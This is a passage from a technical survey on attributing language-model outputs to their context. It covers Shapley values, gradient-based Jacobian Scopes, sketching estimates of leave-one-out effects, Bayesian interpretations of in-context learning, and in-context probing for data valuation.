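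Cohen-Wang and colleagues test their scores with the linear datamodeling score, using subsets of the context instead of subsets of the training data. They also delete the highest-scoring sentences together and measure how much the log-probability of the response falls.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the credit so that the parts always add up to the whole. Let $v(S)$ be the log-probability of the output when the context contains only the items in $S$. With $n$ items, the value of item $i$ is

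$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

An item's Shapley value is the average change when we add the item to a context, over all the orders in which we could add the items one by one. In the conference example, the London sentence gets 3.00 and the conference sentence gets 0, because the effect of adding the conference sentence averages +1.10 with the London sentence present and −1.10 without it. The values now add up to the correct total, but a reader who saw only the zero might conclude that the conference sentence was as irrelevant as the one about lunch.

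Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating every subset of the context, and 50 sentences have about $10^{15}$ subsets. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by replacing the language model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, for which the exact calculation is fast. For each context token, the method stores a vector that represents the words before it in its sentence. To explain a response token, it computes a similar vector for the question and the response so far, then looks up the closest stored vectors. A subset of the context has a value of 1 if the closest vector in it belongs to the same token as the one being explained, and 0 otherwise. The method uses these values to calculate a Shapley value for each context token. Once the vectors are stored, computation time grows only in proportion to the length of the context.

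The values are exact for the classifier but not for the language model. A context token can get positive credit only if it is identical to the response token, so the words "four hundred" couldn't get credit for an output of "400". The conference sentence couldn't get credit for "London" either, because it doesn't contain that word.

On QuoteSum, where people marked the passage that each key word in an answer came from, TokenShapley picked the right passage 92.5% of the time with Llama-3-8B. A method that directly compares the model's internal vectors did so 83.9% of the time. The labels show where the evidence is, so this test is closer to corroborative attribution. Xiao and colleagues also compared TokenShapley with ContextCite on three other datasets. The simplest involves looking up one value in a list of randomly generated pairs, and both methods were right every time once ContextCite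 had 64 runs. The table gives the results for the other two.

| Method | Match with labelled answer sentences (F1) | Fall in log-probability after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, 8 runs | 0.329 | 0.88 |
| ContextCite, 64 runs | 0.405 | 1.38 |
| TokenShapley | 0.417 | 1.01 |
| Comparing internal vectors | 0.178 | 0.72 |

The middle column gives scores for the top five sentences on 1,000 examples from Natural Questions, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column gives results for Llama-3-8B on 1,000 news summaries. TokenShapley was slightly better at finding the labelled answer, but ContextCite with 64 runs found sentences whose deletion had a larger effect on the model. Xiao and colleagues point out that ContextCite optimises this second measure directly. Their caution is fair, but only the second measure tests whether the output depended on the text.

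### Gradients

A gradient score replaces deletion with a very small change. A model represents each input token as a vector, called an embedding, and turns the sequence of embeddings into a final hidden vector $h$, from which it computes the probabilities of the next token. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, choose a direction $v$ in the space of hidden vectors and define the score of token $t$ as

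$$\Big\| v^\top \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_t} \Big\|,$$

where $x_t$ is the token's embedding. This is the furthest that $h$ can move along $v$, per unit of change in the embedding, when the change is very small. One backward pass gives the score of every token in the context. In one example it took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass. The method requires access to the weights, however, and each backward pass explains only one position in the output.

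The vector $v$ determines what the score measures. Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises one chosen token's logit, the number from which the model computes that token's probability. The other two variants, Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope, use directions that describe the whole prediction. All three scores are lengths, so they are never negative and don't show whether a token made the output more or less likely.

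As with training examples, the effect of a small change can predict the effect of removal poorly. Suppose that gradually masking the London sentence lowers the probability of "London" in a straight line from 0.60 to 0.01. Extrapolating from the initial slope gives a fall of 0.98 in log-probability, but the actual fall is 4.09. Most of the fall happens towards the end, when the probability is already low and each further reduction is a larger fraction of what remains.

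### How many runs are enough

More terms of the Taylor series can correct the slope. Let $f(u)$ be the log-probability of the output when item $i$ is masked by a fraction $u_i$, so that $u=0$ is the full prompt. Then

$$f(u) = f(0) + \sum_i a_i u_i + \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,u_i u_j + \dots$$

Removing only item $i$ sets $u_i=1$ and leaves the rest at zero, so the output's log-probability changes by $a_i + A_{ii}$ plus higher-order terms in $u_i$ alone. One backward pass gives all the $a_i$. The $A_{ii}$ are harder to find because they are mixed with the interactions $A_{ij}$ between different items.

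Liaw and colleagues use random numbers to isolate each diagonal entry $A_{ii}$ of the matrix $A$. One run can compute $Ag$ for a random vector $g$. Multiplying entry $i$ of $Ag$ by $g_i$ gives $A_{ii}g_i^2$ plus terms that contain $g_ig_j$ for other items $j$. If the random numbers are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, those other terms average to zero over many runs and $A_{ii}$ remains. The full algorithm uses complex random numbers, which also work for the higher orders, and discards extreme estimates before averaging. It then deletes the items with the noisiest estimates one at a time to get their exact scores.

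The number of runs that this takes depends on a stability assumption. For each order $r$ of the series, take the square root of the sum of all the squared coefficients. The theorem requires this number to be at most $\alpha/4^r$ for some finite $\alpha$, so that interactions among many items have rapidly shrinking effects. The algorithm then estimates every leave-one-out value to within $\varepsilon\alpha$, with a probability of 99%, using on the order of

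$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

runs. This number doesn't depend on the length of the context. Adapting an earlier sketching method for training data would take on the order of $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$ runs, up to smaller factors. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method restricted to the same kinds of query can improve on their bound by more than a constant factor.

With the constants in the proof, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ requires more than 110,000 runs, so the algorithm would just delete each item in turn unless the context had more items than that. Each run also takes more compute than an ordinary forward pass because it tracks several orders of derivatives. The constants may be far larger than necessary, but so far the result is more useful for understanding how the number of runs grows than for saving compute on a typical prompt.

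The assumption can also fail for the items that matter most. When the probability of "London" falls linearly, the first four terms of the series contribute 0.98, 0.48, 0.32 and 0.23 to the predicted fall. They add up to 2.02, less than half the true fall of 4.09, and they shrink far too slowly for any finite $\alpha$.

Liaw and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3.2-1B on a prompt of 12 passages, one of which contained the answer. They used the gradient to identify the answer passage, scored it by direct removal, and applied the sketch to the other 11. The estimated size of the coefficients fell over the first four orders, which is consistent with stability when the answer passage stays in the prompt. With eight sketches per trial, the estimates varied less than those of the earlier method. Liaw and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and note that 12 direct deletions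 might have been faster.

### One token or the whole distribution

All the scores so far, apart from the Fisher and Temperature variants, follow the probability of one output. We could instead ask how much the whole distribution over next tokens changes. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ is the distribution with the full context, $Q$ is the distribution without the item, and $M$ is their average, then

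$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if they have no tokens in common. The table compares it with the basic score in three invented cases.

| Effect of the deletion | Score for one token | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| "London" falls from 0.60 to 0.01 and "Warsaw" rises from 0.35 to 0.94 | 4.09 | 0.26 |
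| "London" stays at 0.60, but 0.35 moves from "Warsaw" to "Kraków" | 0 | 0.24 |
| A rare token falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.003 |

The basic score doesn't reflect the second change at all, and the divergence barely reflects the third. The divergence could therefore be misleading when we want to know why a model produced an unlikely word. It is also never negative, so it can't distinguish text that supported the output from text that opposed it. We can compute it only one position at a time, because we can't list every possible response. For a longer response, we would have to add up the divergences at each token.

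Fisher Scope is a gradient version of the same idea. The divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is also zero. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues therefore use its curvature, which they can calculate from the predicted probabilities. If "London" at 0.60 and "Warsaw" at 0.40 were the only possible tokens, raising both logits equally would change nothing, but widening the gap between them by a small amount $\delta$ would produce a divergence of about $0.12\,\delta^2$. Fisher Scope finds the direction in the hidden space in which a small change produces the largest divergence and uses it as $v$, so it still takes only one backward pass.

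Temperature Scope explains the model's confidence. When the hidden vector's direction is fixed, the logits are proportional to its length, so a longer vector makes the distribution more sharply peaked. Using the vector's direction as $v$ shows which input tokens can change its length the most. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues recommend this variant for tasks such as continuing a series of numbers, where the width of the peak indicates the model's uncertainty.

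Their main test replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. They used six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and two tasks: predicting the last word of a passage from LAMBADA, a benchmark that requires clues from many sentences, and translating German into English. The table gives three of the twelve combinations of model and task, and a larger fall is better.

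| Method | Llama-3.2 3B, last word | Qwen2.5 3B, last word | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.34 |
| Input × Gradient | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.16 | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.17 | 1.55 | 0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.17 | 1.41 | 1.20 |

Input × Gradient multiplies each embedding by its gradient, and Integrated Gradients averages gradients over 20 points between an empty input and the real one. The best Scope beat the best older method by a statistically significant margin in 10 of the 12 combinations, and clearly lost only on translation with Gemma-3 4B. Many of the wins were small, and picking the best of three Scopes after seeing the results gives the Scopes a slight advantage.

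Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope did well without information about which token is correct, even though the test measures only that token's probability. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues suggest that the text that shifts the whole distribution is usually also the text that the likely predictions depend on. A simpler explanation may be that Semantic Scope and Input × Gradient are based on the correct token's logit, which can rise without making the token more probable if the other logits rise too. Comparing the Scopes with the gradient of the correct token's log-probability would help show which explanation is right.

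## When removing context measures Bayesian influence

A context-sensitivity score compares two runs of a model at the same weights. For one idealised kind of predictor, the effect of deleting a context item between those runs is an integral of covariances, each with the same form as the Bayesian influence function. That predictor treats the context as evidence about the source of the text and updates a probability distribution over possible sources by Bayes' rule. The evidence is mixed on whether language models behave this way.

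### Beliefs about concepts

Let a concept $\theta$ be anything that could account for the whole context, such as the bias of a coin, the topic of a document or the task that a list of examples illustrates. The predictor starts with a prior $\pi(\theta)$ and updates it on the context items $x_1,\dots,x_n$. It then averages the predictions of all the concepts, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

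$$p(y\mid c)=\int p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid c)\,d\theta, \qquad p(\theta\mid c)\propto \pi(\theta)\prod_i p(x_i\mid\theta)$$

The product assumes that the items are independent once we know the concept. Repeated flips of one coin meet this condition, but consecutive sentences of a story usually don't.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) uses latent concepts to explain in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples in its prompt without changing its weights. It proves that the predictor's error becomes optimal as the number of examples grows, if the prompt's concept is distinct enough from all the others.

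We have good reason to expect training to produce roughly Bayesian predictions, because they would minimize expected loss if the training text came from latent concepts. But a trained model might not reach that minimum, and real text might not have such a simple structure.

### From covariance to deletion

Now put an importance weight $\beta$ on the likelihood of item $i$ and leave the other items at full weight:

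$$p_\beta(\theta\mid c)\propto \pi(\theta)\,p(x_i\mid\theta)^{\beta}\prod_{j\neq i}p(x_j\mid\theta)$$

At $\beta=1$ this is the ordinary posterior, and at $\beta=0$ it is the posterior without item $i$. Let $P_\beta(y)$ be the average of $p(y\mid\theta)$ under this distribution. Differentiating it takes the same steps as for a posterior over weights:

$$\frac{dP_\beta(y)}{d\beta}=\mathrm{Cov}_\beta\big(\log p(x_i\mid\theta),\;p(y\mid\theta)\big)$$

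The covariance is positive if the concepts that make the item likely also make the output likely. The item's loss is its negative log-likelihood, so the derivative equals minus the covariance between that loss and the observable $p(y\mid\theta)$, as in the Bayesian influence function.

Adding up the slope from $\beta=0$ to $\beta=1$ gives the total change:

$$P_1(y)-P_0(y)=\int_0^1 \mathrm{Cov}_\beta\big(\log p(x_i\mid\theta),\;p(y\mid\theta)\big)\,d\beta$$

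The left-hand side is the leave-one-out effect. The identity is exact for effects of any size because it integrates the slope over the full range of $\beta$ instead of extrapolating from the slope at one end. Dividing the covariance by $P_\beta(y)$ before integrating gives the log-probability score $s_i$.

This derivation only combines the standard result for reweighted posteriors with the fundamental theorem of calculus. There seems to be no published version for language models, and the derivation holds for a model only to the extent that the model predicts in this way.

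The identity depends on the independence assumption. Suppose "The capital of Poland is London" precedes "The conference is in that city". Setting the first sentence's weight to zero removes it as evidence about the concept, but it still provides the context needed to interpret "that city". Deleting the sentence removes both the evidence and that context, so the identity no longer describes the deletion. It doesn't describe replacement scores either, because a replacement adds new evidence.

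### One observed head

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads with probability 0.8 or one that lands heads with probability 0.2. Before any flips, the predicted probability of heads is 0.50. After one head, the probability that it is the first coin rises to 0.80, and the predicted probability of heads rises to $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$. The leave-one-out effect of that head is the difference between the two predictions, 0.18.

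With two concepts, the covariance is the product of their posterior probabilities, multiplied by the gap in log-likelihood ($\ln 0.8-\ln 0.2\approx1.386$) and the gap in predictions (0.6).

| Weight on the head | Probability of the 0.8 coin | Prediction of heads | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.208 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.185 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.680 | 0.133 |

The covariance at full weight is about a quarter smaller than the true effect, and the one at zero weight is about a sixth larger. Simpson's rule, which counts the middle value four times, gives $(0.208+4\times0.185+0.133)/6\approx0.180$.

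More evidence doesn't always make the slope at full weight more accurate. After five heads in a row, deleting one lowers the prediction by 0.0017, but the covariance at full weight is only 0.0008. Each head multiplies the odds on the first coin by four, however many heads came before, so deleting one is never a small change to the odds.

The slope works much better if every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The prediction after $n$ flips with $k$ heads is then $(k+1)/(n+2)$, and for a single head the covariance at full weight is exactly $(n+1)/(n+2)$ of the leave-one-out effect, or 86% after five flips and 99% after 100. A slope might therefore be adequate when a model uses the context to estimate a quantity, but poor when it uses the context to choose between a few distinct possibilities, such as which language to write in.

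### Concepts are not weights

The covariance in the coin example is over concepts within a single predictor. The Bayesian influence function that Kreer and colleagues compute for networks is a covariance over weight settings near a checkpoint. The two have the same form, but the identity doesn't make them equal, and deleting a sentence from a prompt doesn't measure a covariance over weights.

The two measures could easily differ. The covariance over weights linked "She" to the French "elle", but reading "She" in a prompt presumably doesn't make "elle" more likely in most English contexts.

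The scores also differ in whether the loss is computed before or after averaging. The Bayesian influence function usually measures the effect on the average loss over settings of the weights, whereas a context score measures the effect on the loss of one prediction that already averages over concepts. In the coin example, deleting the head raises the average of the two coins' losses on heads by 0.42 but raises the loss of the combined prediction by only 0.31.

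A practical advantage of context deletion is that it doesn't require knowing what the concepts are. A single prediction doesn't reveal them. A prediction of 0.50 could come from certainty that the coin is fair or from equal belief in the 0.8 and 0.2 coins. Deleting a head from the context would change the prediction only in the second case, so running the model with and without the head distinguishes the two. If the model is Bayesian, the difference between the two predictions is the integrated covariance.

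### A symmetry that can be tested

A sequence of items is exchangeable if its probability doesn't depend on their order. The idealised predictor has this property because we can multiply the likelihoods in any order. Conversely, a theorem of Bruno de Finetti shows that, under mild conditions, any predictor with this property makes the same predictions as some idealised predictor. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses the theorem to show that, for independent draws from one distribution, in-context learning is Bayesian if and only if the model treats the sequence as exchangeable. Exchangeability depends only on the probabilities the model assigns, so the concepts need not correspond to anything inside the network.

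Exchangeability gives the log-probability score another meaning:

$$s_i=\log\frac{p(y\mid c)}{p(y\mid c_{-i})}=\log\frac{p(x_i,y\mid c_{-i})}{p(x_i\mid c_{-i})\,p(y\mid c_{-i})}$$

The right-hand side is the conditional pointwise mutual information between the item $x_i$ and the output $y$. It compares the probability of seeing both with what it would be if they were independent given the rest of the context. It is symmetric in $x_i$ and $y$, so observing the item changes the log-probability of the output by exactly as much as observing the output changes the log-probability of the item.

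Replacing the 0.2 coin with a fair one shows this with unequal numbers. Seeing a head then lowers the predicted probability of tails from 0.350 to 0.315, and seeing a tail lowers the predicted probability of heads from 0.650 to 0.586. The probabilities fall by different amounts, but both log-probability scores are −0.104.

To run the test on a language model, we would swap the item and the output and compare the two scores. This works only when items and outputs are the same kind of thing and their order carries no meaning. Different scores would show that the model's predictions are not exchangeable.

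The test can miss a common kind of failure when the item comes right before the output. Consider a predictor that keeps one count for heads and one for tails, both starting at 1, and halves both counts before adding each new flip. Its probability of heads is the heads' share of the total count. Suppose the context is two heads and the output is tails. If the item is the earlier head, its score is −0.69 and the swapped score is −0.18. Without the halving, both would be −0.29. If the item is the later head, both scores are −0.69, so the predictor passes even though it gives less weight to older flips. A useful test therefore needs at least one other item between the item and the output that it swaps.

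### What learning curves show

Much of the evidence for Bayesian behaviour comes from how predictions change as a prompt gains examples. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example answers in the voice of a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They measured how likely the model was to answer a new yes-or-no question as the persona would.

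One Bayesian model has two concepts, a persona and its absence. The log-odds of the persona are a prior term plus evidence from the examples. Activation steering, which adds a vector to the language model's hidden states, changes the prior term. Across five personas, the Bayesian model's predictions for steering strengths not used in fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the language model's actual probabilities.

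The fit is impressive, but the evidence term grows in proportion to $N^{1-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $\alpha$ is a fitted constant, rather than in proportion to $N$, as Bayes' rule requires for independent examples. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, going from 100 examples to 99 would remove only 0.05 of the evidence that a single example provides on its own. The simple identity would then greatly overstate the effect of a deletion. The curve also describes how behaviour changes with the number of examples, so a good fit doesn't show that the model responds correctly to the loss of a particular one.

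Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive a learning curve directly from Bayes' rule. For a prompt of $n$ examples from one task, with all other tasks grouped together, the probability of the next example is

$$\frac{\rho^+(P^+)^{Kn+1}+\rho^-(P^-)^{Kn+1}}{\rho^+(P^+)^{Kn}+\rho^-(P^-)^{Kn}}.$$

Here $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the prior probabilities of the right task and the other tasks, and $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities of an example under each. The constant $K$ lets the model learn more or less from each example than it would under exact Bayesian updating. It acts as an importance weight shared by all the examples, so deleting an example changes its weight from $K$ to 0 instead of from 1 to 0. In the two-coin example, $K=0.5$ would reduce the effect of the head from 0.18 to 0.10.

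Arora and colleagues tested the law on small transformers trained on synthetic sequences from five known sources. When they fitted whole learning curves, the Bayesian law had an average error of 0.0279 (relative to the mean probability), slightly worse than three non-Bayesian curves with errors of 0.0268 to 0.0274. When they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had the lowest error, 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the next-best curve. The fitted priors were also roughly uniform, as expected from training data drawn equally from all five sources.

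They report that the law also predicts the behaviour of real language models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The extrapolation result is decent evidence that the Bayesian form describes something real. But curves with no Bayesian interpretation fit the complete synthetic data about as well, so a close fit alone can't establish how the model learns.

Recent theory explains how a trained network could come close to the ideal Bayesian predictor. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study regression tasks in which each prompt comes from one of several task types. They split the expected error into the Bayes gap, which measures how far the trained model is from the ideal predictor, and the uncertainty that even the ideal predictor would have. Their upper bound on the Bayes gap shrinks as the training prompts become longer and more numerous.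 A larger network lowers one term of the bound but raises another. The ideal predictor's uncertainty about the task type falls exponentially as it sees more examples.

However, Wakayama and Suzuki's proof covers a simplified transformer that averages its representations of the examples, so their order can't affect the result. This design guarantees exchangeability, which ordinary language models may not have. Wakayama and Suzuki also show that their bound on the Bayes gap increases when the inputs in a prompt differ from those in training. This may matter for context scores because deleting context can leave a prompt unlike anything in the training data.

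### How models count evidence

Coin flips allow a more direct test because we can calculate the correct prediction after every flip. *BayesBench* (2026) gives models 100 flips, one per turn, from coins with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of heads. The models' predictions usually move in the right direction, but those of smaller models often stay too close to 0.5, and those of larger models often move too far towards 0 or 1.

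A shared importance weight could explain the smaller models' caution but not the larger models' overconfidence. If every coin bias is equally likely beforehand, giving all flips more weight can move the prediction toward the observed proportion of heads but not past it. Explaining the larger models' overconfidence would require a prior that favours very unfair coins, or a different way of updating.

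Older flips may also count for less than recent ones. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) used 50 flips with a 75% chance of heads followed by 50 with a 25% chance. They fitted a discount factor $\gamma$, by which the predictor multiplies its existing counts before adding a new flip. Bayesian updating for a fixed coin has $\gamma=1$. With a smaller $\gamma$, the total weight of all past flips cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, however long the sequence is. The table adds this limit to their fitted values.

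| Model | Discount factor | Maximum evidence, in flips |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |

Gupta and colleagues attribute most departures from Bayesian prediction to poor priors and describe the discounting as slight. All their models favoured heads before seeing any flips, but this doesn't affect the identity, which holds for any prior. However, a model with an effective memory of two flips is far from ideal Bayesian prediction for a coin with a fixed bias. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) also reports discount factors below 1 for Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, in experiments with dice and normally distributed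 numbers.

Both experiments changed the source halfway through, and a Bayesian predictor that allowed for a changing coin would also give less weight to old flips. The results are therefore stronger evidence against updating on one fixed concept, which the identity assumes, than against Bayesian updating in general. If older flips are discounted, deleting a flip also moves every earlier flip one place closer to the output and increases the weight of those flips, so the score combines the effect of the missing flip with the effect of this shift.

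### Martingale tests and the order of items

Falck and colleagues tested another consequence of exchangeability, the martingale property. If we sample more flips from a predictor's own output and append them to the prompt, they add no new information about the coin, so on average they shouldn't change the prediction.

Falck and colleagues gave the models 50 real flips and then sampled 25 or 100 more. With 25 sampled flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, although GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Departures were more common with 100. In a test with 100 normally distributed numbers, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and two sizes of GPT-3 clearly failed, while GPT-3.5 did not. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a test that described patients' symptoms and diagnoses in words.

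Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. This seems right if Bayesian means exact Bayesian prediction, but they acknowledge that small errors accumulate over long samples. If a model had a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it would have a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 steps. A context score needs only the probability of one output, which could be accurate even if long samples accumulate errors.

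Passing the martingale test wouldn't be enough either, because the predictor that halves its counts passes it even though its predictions depend on the order of the flips. After one head, this predictor gives heads a probability of 0.75. Another head would raise this to 0.875 and a tail would lower it to 0.375, so the average is $0.75\times0.875+0.25\times0.375=0.75$, as the martingale property requires.

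Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction and measure the extra loss compared with a Bayesian predictor. After 256 coin flips, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for Qwen2.5-14B. After four flips, the 7B model's predictions, averaged over orderings, diverged by 0.011 bits from the Bayesian predictions and by about 0.145 bits from the raw proportion of heads. The four-flip result is more informative because the Bayesian prediction and the raw proportion are almost the same after 256 flips.

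Low extra loss suggests that the model predicts well, but attribution requires more precision. In the test with 256 flips, the 7-billion-parameter model's probability of heads was off by about 0.04 on average. With equal numbers of heads and tails, deleting one head should change the Bayesian prediction by only about 0.002. The error is about 20 times the effect a context score would have to measure. Much of the error may cancel when we subtract the prediction without that head from the prediction with it, but nobody has shown that it does.

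Chlon and colleagues traced much of the order effect to the way transformers encode position. When they restarted the position numbers within each example, the variance of Qwen2.5-7B's predictions across orderings fell by a factor of about 21, though the average loss rose slightly. In small transformers trained from scratch without any position information, the order effect disappeared. Removing position information from Qwen2.5-7B badly damaged performance on a task where the first example had a special meaning, so it isn't a general solution.

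Averaging predictions over several orderings is a safer remedy when the order is arbitrary, as it often is for retrieved documents. On factual questions with 3 to 60 passages of evidence, averaging reduced the loss by 0.104 per token for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and by 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A score could therefore depend much more on an arbitrary ordering in the Qwen model than in the Llama model. Averaging multiplies the number of runs, and although it removes the effect of order, it does not make the model Bayesian in other respects.

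### Irrelevant context and written reasoning

If an item has the same probability under every concept, its covariance with any output is zero, and so is its score. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) found large effects from context that should have been irrelevant. When models had to choose a pronoun for one person, the pronoun used for an unrelated person was one of the best predictors of the models' choice. In 19% to 52% of cases, depending on the model, this dependence on context remained after the researchers accounted for the context's effects on each answer separately.

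This can be consistent with Bayesian prediction. If texts about women tend to mention several women, a pronoun for one person is weak evidence about the next person's gender. But a user who sees a high score for the unrelated sentence could easily assume that the model treated it as information about the specific person. Even when a score equals an integrated covariance, the concept behind it may be a general pattern in the training text rather than the fact the user cares about.

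More recent models can calculate Bayesian posteriors explicitly. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models a prior, the probability of each possible experimental result, and a series of results for fictional proteins, then asked for the posterior. Without written reasoning, every model, including Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-35B, answered inaccurately. With reasoning, the newer models were almost exact on the version with a simple formula. On a harder version, Gemini-2.5-Pro succeeded only when it could run code.

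These results show that a model can apply Bayes' rule when a prompt specifies the problem, but the identity concerns the next-token probabilities themselves. Written reasoning can make a context score less informative. If the reasoning already contains the answer, deleting an experimental result from the prompt might barely change the answer's probability, even though the model needed that result to calculate the answer.

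## Using the prompt to estimate the influence of training data

In-context probing estimates the value of a training example by placing it in the prompt and measuring how much it changes the model's loss on a task. It requires no gradients or retraining, only the probability of an answer with and without the example. For a candidate example $z$ and a task with question $x$ and answer $y$, the score is

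$$s(z) = \log p_w(y\mid z,x)-\log p_w(y\mid x).$$

This is the leave-one-out score of $z$ in a prompt that contains only $z$ and the question. Jiao, Gao and Xiong (2024) argued in *In-Context Probing Approximates Influence Function for Data Valuation* that this score also approximates the effect of training on $z$.

To score an example on many tasks at once, they calculate the share of tasks for which $s(z)$ is positive. This score ignores the size of each change. Suppose an example raises the log-probability of the answer by 0.01 on 60 tasks and lowers it by 1 on 40 others. Its score is 0.60, which suggests that the example helps, but the average change is −0.39.

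### From a prompt to a gradient step

The argument assumes that an example in the prompt acts like one small step of training on it. If $w' = w-\eta\nabla\ell_z(w)$ are the weights after a step of size $\eta$, the assumption is

$$\log p_w(y\mid z,x)\approx \log p_{w'}(y\mid x).$$

The rest is calculus. For a small step, the loss $\ell_q$ on the query changes by

$$\ell_q(w')-\ell_q(w)\approx -\eta\,\nabla\ell_q(w)\cdot\nabla\ell_z(w).$$

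In the earlier example with the data 0, 1 and 5, the two gradients at $w=2$ are −2 and −3. A step of 0.01 on the point 5 should therefore change the query loss by −0.060, and the actual change is −0.0596. If the assumption holds, in-context probing should rank examples in the same order as GradSim, because GradSim is the same dot product of gradients.

The case for the assumption comes from linear attention, a simplified form of attention. In a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, a gradient step on an input $k$, with learning rate $\eta$ and gradient $e$ at the layer's output, changes the output for a new input $q$ by $-\eta e\,(k\cdot q)$. Linear attention represents each context token by a key $k$ and a value $v$, and adds $v\,(k\cdot q)$ to the output at a later token with query $q$. The two changes are equal if $v=-\eta e$.

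For example, suppose a layer has a single weight of 0, and we train it for one gradient step on an input of 2 with a target of 3. If the loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.1, the weight becomes 0.6, so an input of 1 now gives 0.6. Linear attention with a key of 2, a value of 0.3 and a query of 1 gives the same output, $0.3\times2\times1=0.6$.

This shows that attention can imitate a gradient step, but not that a language model's values are the gradients of its own loss. Ordinary attention also rescales its weights to add up to 1, so with only one token to attend to, it would output 0.3 for every query. The construction leaves out the multilayer perceptrons too.

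*On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution* (Jiao, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper, replaces the approximate equality with a proportionality between the two log-probabilities. This isn't enough for the derivation, which requires the changes in log-probability to be proportional. Suppose a training step on an example raises the log-probability of an answer from −2.0 to −1.9, and putting the example in the prompt instead always gives 1.1 times the log-probability after training, here −2.09. The prompt then lowers the log-probability, even though training on the same example raises it.

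### The limit of strong localisation

The same dot product appears in the local Bayesian influence function when the localisation strength $\gamma$ is large. The leading term contains the inverse of the Hessian plus damping, which we can expand when $\gamma$ is much larger than every curvature in $H$:

$$(H+\gamma I)^{-1}=\frac1\gamma I-\frac1{\gamma^2}H+\dots$$

Only the first term matters in the limit, so the influence on the query loss approaches

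$$-\frac1\gamma\,\nabla\ell_q(w^*)\cdot\nabla\ell_z(w^*).$$

This equals the effect of one gradient step of size $1/\gamma$. In the three-point example, the dot product is 6 and the Hessian is 3. At $\gamma=3$, the leading term of the influence is −1, while the limiting formula gives −2. At $\gamma=300$, the values are −0.0198 and −0.0200.

In-context probing therefore approximates the Bayesian influence function only if a prompt acts like a gradient step and localisation is strong. But strong localisation also removes the Bayesian function's sensitivity to the curvature and wider shape of the loss, which is what distinguishes it from GradSim. No published work seems to compare in-context probing with the Bayesian influence function.

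### Does a prompt act like a training step?

Jiao and colleagues cite several studies in which small transformers, given linear regression problems in the prompt, make predictions that match those of gradient descent. The evidence they cite for language models in the first version of their paper is more mixed. Dai and colleagues (2023) found that in-context examples and fine-tuning produce similar attention weights, but Deutch and colleagues (2024) found the same similarity in models that can't learn in context. Shen and colleagues (2024) point out that the order of examples in a prompt can change the output, whereas one gradient step on the average loss of those examples gives the same result in any order.

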